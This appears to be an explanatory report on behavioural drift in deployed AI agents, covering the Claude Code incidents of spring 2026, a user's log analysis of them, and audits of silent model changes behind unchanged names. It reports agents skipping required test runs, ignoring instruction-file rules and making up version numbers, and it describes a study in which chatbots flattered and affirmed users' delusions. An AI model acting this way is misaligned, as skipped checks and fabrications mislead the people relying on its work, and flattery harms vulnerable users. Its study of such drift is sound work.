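# Behavioural drift in deployed AI agents: changes in verbosity, decision speed and instruction-following while knowledge stays intact

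## What is behavioural drift, and which parts of a deployed agent can change?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, reasons about it, calls tools such as a file editor or a web search, and acts on the results. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts on comparable tasks, beyond the usual variation between runs of the same agent. A drifting agent may write longer or shorter replies, check less before it acts, or stop following its standing instructions, the rules that should hold for every later turn. It may still correctly answer every question it could before.

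Suppose a developer uses a coding agent on a project whose instruction file contains the rule "run the tests before every commit". In March the developer asks for a fix to a date function that fails in leap years. The agent opens six files, edits one, runs the tests, commits the change and reports in two sentences. In May the developer asks for a very similar fix. The agent opens one file, edits it, commits the change without running the tests and writes five paragraphs about what it did. If the developer asks, it can still recite the rule and explain how leap years work.

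Verbosity is the length of the agent's visible output for a given task, and here it went up. Pace is how much the agent reasons, reads and checks before it acts, and here the agent acted sooner. Adherence is the share of occasions on which the agent obeys a standing instruction, out of all the occasions on which the instruction applies: fifteen test runs before twenty commits make 75%. The skipped test run counts under both pace and adherence. Had the file contained no rule about tests, only pace would have changed. (And one careless commit in May is not drift. The developer would need to see the same thing over many similar tasks.)

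An agent's pace has to be measured in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and in steps such as opening a file, because time in seconds also depends on how busy the servers are and how the provider runs the model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a paid service that delivers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same Claude model. An agent on that service can read the same files, run the same tests and finish in half the time. Step counts show changes in how the agent works. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from medium to extra-high, with the same weights and surrounding software, increased its average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4.

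Token counts can also mislead. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, found that the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median solved run. An agent given harder problems will look slower and more thorough even if it hasn't changed, which is why the definition of drift requires comparable tasks.

### One request, from the keyboard to the weights

Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, describes what happens when a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presses enter. The program combines the new message with the system prompt (the opening instructions), tool descriptions, the project's instruction file, the conversation so far and any files already loaded, and sends them in one request. Software on the server splits the text into tokens and converts each to a number. The model processes these numbers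 using its weights, billions of values fixed by training, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes. When the tokens form a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the server.

A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment. The harness is the software around the model, though usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records that some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, while others use "harness" for everything except the model.

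Nothing a user types changes the model's weights. Only the provider can replace them, or whoever runs the model if its weights are public. Whether the user would notice a replacement depends on the model name in the request. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each of its model IDs points to one fixed snapshot, and any update gets a new ID. Other names can stay the same when the snapshot changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots for "chat-latest" on 7 October and 24 November, and a developer who doesn't read it could learn of the switch only from the replies.

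The serving software sits between the request and the weights. It includes the router that assigns requests to machines, the safety classifiers, and the code that picks each token. Only the provider can change it, and users cannot see it. Anthropic names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly, and says the differences are usually minor. However, its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a more serious case, in which a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in early August 2025, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's engineers could not at first distinguish the resulting complaints from the usual ones, so a single user had little chance of recognising the fault.

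A company that builds its own agent writes the system prompt, while in a consumer app the provider writes it. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company revises the prompts of its apps from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version for current models, but some chats, such as those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. A user's chat could therefore run on new instructions even though the public page has not changed.

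Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The user can usually choose it, but most people leave the default, which differs between models. Anthropic's *Effort* says that Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium. A developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 by changing only the model name therefore gets a lower effort setting along with the new weights. The same document distinguishes pace from verbosity on recent models. It says that effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and advises developers who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt.

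The context changes on every turn as user messages, tool results and the model's own output are added to it. When a session grows too long, many harnesses also remove material through compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. The user may still see the whole conversation on screen, while the model receives only a summary of the older part. According to Anthropic's guide to memory in Claude Code, the main project instruction file returns in full after compaction, but a rule that the user gave only in conversation can disappear.

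Saved memory is whatever the harness stores on disk and loads into later sessions. Claude Code keeps two kinds: an instruction file that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself, which are on by default in local sessions. Both are plain text, so users can read, edit or delete them, but a note's effect is harder to judge than its content. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a new self-description that favoured short, decisive answers, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the old description. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 at the start to 7.0 with the new description and memories, then fell only to 5.4 after the old description was restored. The experiment used five tasks and one model family. The score may also have stayed high simply because the memories recorded users who wanted speed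 and confidence, so the restored agent was still reading requests for that style.

### Why fixed weights do not mean fixed behaviour

A model's weights turn a context into probabilities, so a different context produces different probabilities even when the weights stay the same. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) represents an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ is what the deployer supplies from outside (persona, memory, standing rules) and P is the form of the task and prompt. The paper studies replacing M with M′ while Σ and P stay fixed, but much of the drift in deployed agents happens when Σ or P changes and M does not. The notation omits the serving software and settings such as effort, which can also change.

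Chance adds to this, because the server draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. Each token then becomes part of the context for the next, so an agent that happens to open a different file first will read different text and may reach a very different result. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures this variation by giving unchanged models the same prompts twenty or thirty times.

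Published results on how much the harness matters in practice seem to conflict. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each model-harness pair. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model could reach the policy only by searching for it. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, showed no harness effect. The difference in harness effect between models was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so it is plausible but not established.

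*SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, and the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, and most of its variance comes from the tasks and from luck; even the choice of model explained only 2.7%. If agents solve around half the tasks, 0.3% corresponds to typical differences of two or three percentage points between harnesses. Older models were more sensitive to the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, compared with 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

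These results are reasonably consistent if we distinguish task success from conduct. A strong model will often fix the bug in any decent harness. Whether it follows the rules it was given while doing so has to be measured separately, because a benchmark that records only "solved" or "failed" doesn't capture it.

### Three timescales, and sudden steps

Within one session, the context fills up and the harness may compact it, while the weights and saved files can stay unchanged. Each new session starts with a fresh context, so a change can persist only through something that outlives the session, such as a memory file. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same models with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, and found that the biased memories degraded tool use in every model tested. Over weeks or months, provider updates or retraining can change the weights,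 serving software, system prompt and defaults for every user of a service at once.

These differences help with diagnosis. If an agent behaves normally again in a new session, the old context probably caused the change. If the change persists in a new session but disappears when memory is switched off, the saved notes are the likely cause. Otherwise, the remaining possible causes are the instruction files, the settings and the provider.

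Conversations with users do not currently retrain the underlying model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with new weights arriving in separate releases. When a model looks up a saved note about a user, only its context changes. Continual learning, in which the weights update during use, had not reached leading models at scale when the initiative wrote in January 2026.

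Despite its name, behavioural drift is abrupt in many documented cases. A model name such as "chat-latest" switches to new weights on a particular day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints in spring 2026 to three changes, each of which had a release date. Behaviour can also change abruptly within a session. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, found that some models changed their manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

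### Two meanings of "intact knowledge"

Stored knowledge means the facts and skills that a model can still produce when prompted suitably. Capability loss means that the model can do less even with its best prompt and settings. An agent that fails a task at low effort because it skipped a file, but solves it at high effort, has not lost capability. Hallie gives users much the same test for a wrong answer, which is to ask whether the model didn't know enough or didn't try hard enough.

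If an agent's weights have not changed, then by definition the knowledge stored in them has not changed either. But the agent can still lose knowledge that exists only in its context, such as documentation for a software library released after training, because compaction can remove it. Faulty serving software can also make the agent less capable while its weights stay intact. One of the 2025 bugs sometimes discarded the most probable token, and no prompt could have reliably fixed that.

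If an agent's weights have changed, we can't assume its knowledge is intact without testing it. Neural networks tend to overwrite old learning when they learn new material, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's skills and safety training occupy the same weights, with no barrier between them. Testing is also needed when a provider cuts costs by using a copy of the model with weights rounded to lower precision, because rounding changes the weights slightly.

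The results of such tests can depend on the model's settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) further trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful answered like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured tendencies, such as compliance with harmful requests, rather than factual knowledge. But a retrained model could likewise pass a knowledge test at one reasoning setting and fail it at another, and an operator may be running the agent at the setting where it fails.

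## What happened to Claude Code in March and April 2026?

In spring 2026, many Claude Code users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), they traded prompts and benchmarks on X, GitHub and Reddit to work out what had changed. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes to Claude Code that also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

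The company said that the changes had not affected its API, through which developers use the models directly, or its inference layer, the software that serves them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that account and wrote that the complaints had a real basis, but that the fault lay in the harness and not in the models. If that is right, each model kept the same weights while a setting, the context and the system prompt changed.

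### The lower default effort, from 4 March

When Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February, it ran at high effort. Some users found that it used many tokens and reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March.

Anthropic told Max and Team subscribers about the new default, and how to change it, in the release notes *claude-code v2.1.68*. The program also showed a dialog about the change. Some users still missed it. In a Hacker News thread started by bcherny, one user wrote that they learned of the change only after output quality collapsed, and that they lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic then added start-up notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium effort.

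Claude Code's default returned to high effort in two stages, although Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April. According to the changelog, that day's change covered Team and Enterprise customers, people who pay by API key, and those who use Claude through other cloud providers. Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back on 22 April, with Anthropic's *claude-code v2.1.117*. So a Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the setting worked at medium effort for seven weeks, rather than the five that Anthropic's date implies. When Anthropic (2026) introduced Opus 4.8 in late May, it set the default to high.

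This was a change of pace, and anyone could undo it with one command.

### The caching bug, from 26 March

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning to the server with the rest of the conversation, so the agent can see what it did and why. The server keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called the cache, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again on each turn. It deletes the cache after a period of inactivity.

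Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume an old session. After an hour's break, the cached copy of the session is gone, and the server has to process the whole session again. To reduce that processing, Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, on the first request after the break.

Suppose the agent has been fixing a date function. Early on, it reasoned that it must leave a similar function alone because the billing code depends on it.

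1. The developer goes to lunch for 70 minutes, comes back and sends a message. Claude Code tells the server to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The point about the billing code disappears. (So far this is the intended design.)
2. The agent reasons about the new message and edits a file. On the next turn the order to keep only one block still applies, which it shouldn't, and so more of the reasoning disappears.
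3. The same thing happens on every turn until the developer closes the program. The agent can see a growing list of its own edits, with almost no reasons attached.
4. If the developer sends a message while a tool is running, that counts as a new turn. The agent then loses even the reasoning behind the step it is in the middle of.

Users saw the agent repeat itself and choose odd tools. Its stored knowledge was intact, but it would have had to guess if the developer had asked why it was leaving the second function alone.

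The bug also made the deletions counterproductive. Each one changed the conversation, so the text no longer matched the cached copy and the server had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April but has not published the share of sessions affected. That share may have been small, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

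### The length limit, from 16 to 20 April

Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and writes noticeably more than Opus 4.6. Anthropic tried to shorten its output through training, the interface and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

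Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the 3% fall, because Anthropic does not name the evaluation or say whether the figure means percentage points, and it blames the line in combination with other prompt changes. A team that runs many evaluations will also see some fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same fall, though they are closely related.

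The 25-word limit on text between tool calls plausibly damaged code because it also limited the notes that the agent could use later. Anthropic says that the wordiness of Opus 4.7 helps it on hard problems. If this explanation is correct, the agents did worse because they obeyed a standing instruction.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

The tests did catch the first problem. They showed slightly worse results at medium effort, but Anthropic judged that the shorter wait was worth it. An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on the hardest ones, which some users care about most.

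The caching bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code for their work. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and few automated tests are likely to wait that long. Two unrelated changes, the display change already mentioned and an internal-only experiment with message queues, made the bug harder to reproduce. The engineers needed over a week to find the cause. When they later gave their automated reviewer the faulty code and the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

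The length limit passed testing because the first set of evaluations was too narrow. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

Each change reached different users on different dates, so together the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. The early complaints, in March, looked much like those any product receives.

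### The log analysis

A much more detailed complaint had appeared three weeks before Anthropic's explanation, as issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates it to 2 April and gives its title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that filed it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

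The issue rests on an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Press accounts credit the analysis to Laurenzo, but the logs seem to belong to someone else. benvanik (2026) posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which names an engineer called Ben as the person behind the sessions. The text was written by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the issue complains about.

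The main measure is files read per edit, which is the number of times the agent opens a file with its Read tool divided by the number of times it changes one with its Edit tool. It is a good, simple measure of pace because anyone can compute it from ordinary logs without a judge to score the work. It averaged 6.6 from 30 January to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March.

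Other measures moved in the same direction. The share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the first of those periods to 33.7% in the last. The engineer interrupted the agent 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the last. The analysis also reports that the agent followed instructions less closely. The project's instruction file forbade abbreviated variable names such as "buf" and "len", but the agent began using them again even though the file was still in its context. The analysis gives examples of this but no rate.

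The figure for edits to "unread" files sounds worse than it is. According to the changelog, until 1 April the Edit tool required the agent to open a file with Read before editing it, so most of these edits were probably to files that the agent had read or written earlier in the session.

### How long was the hidden reasoning?

The logs also contain the agent's reasoning, but Claude Code began to hide it on 5 March, and by 12 March none was visible. To make up for the missing reasoning, the analysis uses each reasoning block's signature, a long string of characters that the program has to send back with the block to continue the conversation.

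In 7,146 blocks, the logs contained both the reasoning and its signature. Their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so longer reasoning almost always came with a longer signature. Signature length can therefore be used to estimate the length of hidden reasoning. Figures elsewhere in the analysis imply about 2.65 characters of signature per character of reasoning, so a signature of 1,590 characters would mean about 600 characters of reasoning.

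Using this estimate, benvanik reports that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" and that it affected neither the reasoning nor its budget. He also warned that when Claude analyses logs with the reasoning hidden, it may wrongly conclude that there was none.

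Cherny's statement about the display is consistent with what outsiders can see. Wang (2026), who studied these signatures, cites Anthropic's documentation that a block carries the same signature whether its reasoning is summarised or left out. If so, the estimate works equally well for hidden reasoning, which answers Cherny's warning. Most of the estimated fall also came before Claude Code hid any reasoning. Cherny did not deny the fall, and he named two changes that could have contributed to it, the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking". Adaptive thinking arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn.

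The estimate has two weaknesses. The visible text may have been a summary, so the character counts are better as a relative measure than as an absolute one. The starting value of 2,200 also seems to rest on few blocks. The median for all blocks before 8 March was only about 550 to 600 characters, so most of them must come from the later weeks of that period, when reasoning was already short.

### Do the dates fit?

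For the most part, Anthropic's explanation can't be treated as confirmation of the log analysis because the dates don't match, even though both concern the same product in the same weeks. The table shows the weekly ratio from benvanik beside the product changes.

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking (9 February) |
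| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered (4 March); reasoning starts to disappear from view (5 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Longer context by default on some plans (13 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Edit tool accepts files viewed through the shell (1 April) |

The length limit can be ruled out because it began two weeks after the logs end. The caching bug began on 26 March, when the ratio was already low, but it could have made the last week worse. Interruptions per thousand tool calls roughly doubled after 23 March, from 5.9 to 11.4, but the ratio hardly changed.

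The remaining possible cause is the lower default effort. Its timing could explain a further decline in March, but the ratio had already fallen from 6.3 to 3.2 before the change. The estimated length of reasoning did not drop after 4 March either, which makes sense if the engineer wasn't using the default. In the Hacker News thread under bcherny's reply, the engineer, posting as "noxa", wrote that the reasoning was short even at maximum effort and with adaptive thinking switched off.

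The arrival of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking is the best explanation based on timing alone, because the ratio fell from 5.2 that week to 2.8 the next. But Opus 4.6 was a new model with new weights, so this would not be a case of an unchanged model behaving differently. And if noxa had adaptive thinking switched off from the start (the post doesn't give a date), adaptive thinking couldn't explain the fall.

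Some separate evidence implicates adaptive thinking. Another user sent Cherny five sessions with bad results. Cherny found that all five had run at high effort, but that the agent had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages. Its answers were correct on turns with long reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the turns with made-up details, and suggested switching it off. The user did so and reported similar failures. Five sessions picked out by an unhappy user can't settle whether adaptive thinking was at fault, and Anthropic's later explanation does not mention it.

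### How far can one engineer's logs be trusted?

The biggest problem is that the work changed, so the tasks before and after were probably not comparable. According to benvanik, the engineer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, on two parts of one project. In early March, the engineer ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, with agents that started other agents. An agent that writes new code has less to read than one that repairs old code, so the ratio can fall even if the agent has not changed.

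The first two rows of the table support the same conclusion, because the largest fall in the series, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened before any of the known changes. The baseline is also short, as the engineer had lost the detailed logs for most of January.

A ratio of 2.0 is also not low in general. SyFI TraceLab, a collection of logs from 43 developers, contains about 64,000 Read calls and 37,000 Edit calls by Claude, or 1.7 reads per edit. It also contains 159,000 shell commands, some of which will have displayed files without being counted as reads. Compared with these logs, the 6.6 of early February is unusually high. The ratio is useful for comparing an agent with its own past on similar work, but a target value for all agents would mean little.

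Some of the other figures in the analysis are misleading. The engineer wrote a script that stops the agent from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point". According to the analysis, the script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the engineer appears to have written it in response to the March problems, so it could hardly have fired earlier. API requests also rose 80-fold from February to March, according to the analysis, but its February figures are 5,608 user prompts and only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally causes at least one request, so many of the February requests must be missing and the 80-fold rise can't be right.

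The most popular theory that spring was that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly limited Claude's reasoning to save it. This theory calls for the same caution. Fortune reported on 14 April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in a few months, and that some observers doubted the company had enough capacity. Anthropic told Axios that the change in default effort was unrelated to computing limits.

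The analysis tests the theory by hour of the day and concludes that reasoning was "being rationed", because the typical signature length varied 2.6-fold across the day before 8 March and 8.8-fold afterwards. However, the higher figure depends on two hours of the night that contain only 63 of the more than 10,000 blocks. Without them, the variation is 2.6-fold, the same as before. Reasoning was also shorter in the evening and at night than during working hours, when one would expect the servers to be busiest.

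This does not disprove the theory, because rationing at all hours would leave no such pattern. Two people in the Hacker News thread also reported a similar decline in Claude outside Claude Code, one through GitHub Copilot and the other in a harness that had changed little since December. None of Anthropic's three changes could have affected them. Either something else had also changed, or they were seeing the ordinary variation of a tool they had started to distrust.

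## How often do services change behind an unchanged model name?

Outside audits suggest that the service behind an unchanged model name has a fair chance of changing at least once in a year. That chance depends heavily on the provider and on what counts as a change.

An audit has to start before the chatbot changes, because providers don't keep old versions available for comparison. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that researchers therefore cannot go back and study its earlier answers. The Claude users who suspected a wider decline in spring 2026 had the same problem, since few of them had asked the model the same questions in January.

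Outsiders mostly have to infer changes from a model's output, because providers' documents give them little help. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot, and only two publish a list showing which snapshot each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in service is the one described in its safety documents. Six have terms of use that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage benchmarking.

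### Hourly checks of 189 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) ran the widest search for such changes, reported in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Because they watched some endpoints for longer than others, the fair comparison is changes per endpoint per year.

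| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Likely changes | Combined years of observation | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
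| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Most of these rates rest on very few events. Fireworks' nine changes are compatible with a true rate of about one to four a year, and DeepSeek's zero is uninformative. OpenAI's zero is more informative because its endpoints would have shown about six changes at the average rate.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, and a company that hosts one still chooses the numerical precision, serving software and hardware. Even though the weights are public, customers can't see what the host is running.

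These figures do not measure the rate of behavioural drift, which could be higher or lower. The method detects any lasting shift in the probabilities, including shifts from new hardware or serving software that no user would notice. In one case on Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

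However, the method can miss the kinds of behavioural change this report covers. A provider could make replies shorter by raising the probability of the token that ends them, without changing the first token. A new system prompt in a consumer app or a new default in a coding agent would also go undetected, because the test bypasses both. The threshold for counting a change was also very strict, at 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average.

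The providers Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used a different test, which needs only the output text, to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight of them changed and stayed changed. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

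Eight changes in 23 days works out at about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier figure. But the endpoints and the test were different, so this doesn't show that changes became more frequent.

### One month of chatbot answers

An auditor has to compare whole answers to learn whether behaviour changed. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, did this through ordinary chat interfaces from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The study tested five configurations, which were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Twice a day, in a fresh chat, each configuration scored 40 actions by US presidents from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. It also gave its confidence and a comment of at most 100 characters.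 Vasilyev collected 16,500 judgments over the month and could identify three changes.

Sonnet 5 behaved differently on six days in September. Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered the end of August 2026. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters, compared with 71.0 on the days when it answered January. It also rated the reforms as less important (3.41 against 3.67) and less disputed among experts. Its scores for the presidential actions changed little, although it gave a score of zero about twice as often.

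Vasilyev compared the difference in comment length with the difference for every other way of picking six days out of 29, and fewer than one in ten thousand produced a gap as large. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the days as interchangeable, and neighbouring days may resemble each other for unrelated reasons. The change on 22 September, in the middle of the episode, is harder to dismiss. Sonnet 5 answered January again that day and its comments returned to their usual length, and both changed back the next day.

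The model may have been different, but the stated cutoff can't settle that, because a model has no record of its own training. It may repeat a date from its system prompt or guess one from its training text, so a new answer may mean only that someone edited the prompt. Sonnet 5 gave both dates at different times on 28 September. The cutoff is useful here because the ratings and the length of the comments changed along with it. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. It was not an early Sonnet 5.5, or at least not the released version, which gave June 2026 as its cutoff.

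Opus 5 shows the opposite failure of the same clue. It gave the end of May 2026 as its cutoff on every day of the experiment, yet on five days between 15 and 21 September its judgments became much more neutral at both effort settings:

- The share of actions that it scored as zero rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at high effort, and from 2.5% to 14.3% at maximum effort, compared with the other days before 22 September.
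- The share of comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" doubled, from 6.2% to 12.5%.
- Its confidence fell by about half a point on the five-point scale, while its comments stayed the same length.

The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev had already seen the data when he picked out the five days, which makes any difference look more impressive than it should. So he also compared all nine days before the release with all the days from the release onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. The cause is unknown, but it was not effort, because both effort settings moved together. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month.

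Mistral's change was the largest, and it lasted. On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a redesigned version of its chatbot. Comments on the presidential actions went from 30.8 to 89.5 characters on average, confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and the scores moved closer to zero. Every day after the move had longer comments and lower confidence than every day before it. Mistral had announced the redesign in its release notes, but its documentation names the models behind the old "Think" mode and not the one behind the new. To the user, the change looked mainly like a renamed menu option. (The prompt was identical throughout, including the limit of 100 characters, so this is a near-tripling of verbosity that broke no instruction.)

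Only Gemini showed no identifiable change. Three changes across four models in 30 days is a lot, but the month may not have been typical, because it included the launches of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and Mistral's redesign. The questions have no agreed answers, so the audit shows changes in judgment and manner but not whether the models' knowledge stayed the same. The drift was mostly small. A model's scores for the presidential actions changed less over 25 days than two models' scores differed on the same day, except for Mistral and for the two Opus settings compared with each other.

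### The same API name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change. They had another language model play a user showing signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking in 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models. Graders counted the harmful behaviours in each reply, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and the helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They weighted each behaviour by its strength.

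An earlier benchmark had run the same 14 opening prompts through the API in mid-August 2025. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated them in early October, the results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" had reversed, from harmful behaviours outweighing helpful ones roughly tenfold to helpful ones leading by a similar factor. Results for "chatgpt-4o-latest" stayed about level, which makes it unlikely that the test itself had changed. The size of the reversal is less certain, because a language model graded this comparison. The human graders who scored the October conversations also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but only by about 2.6 to 1.

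OpenAI's change to the model was consistent with its documentation, which describes "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. However, anyone who read the August results in October and assumed they still described "GPT-5" would have been badly wrong.

The audit also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. GPT-4o behaved very differently on the two, although OpenAI presents them as closely matched. The API version scored 12.7 per reply for harmful behaviour and 0.3 for helpful behaviour, while the website version scored 7.4 and 2.4. The website version suggested seeking help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website than through the API, but with only 14 conversations per version, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

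Kirgis and colleagues list several things that could differ between the API and the apps, including system prompts, safety filters and extra training. This limits what we can learn from the API audits about apps such as Claude Code, which Anthropic changed in spring 2026 without changing the API.

### Longer series

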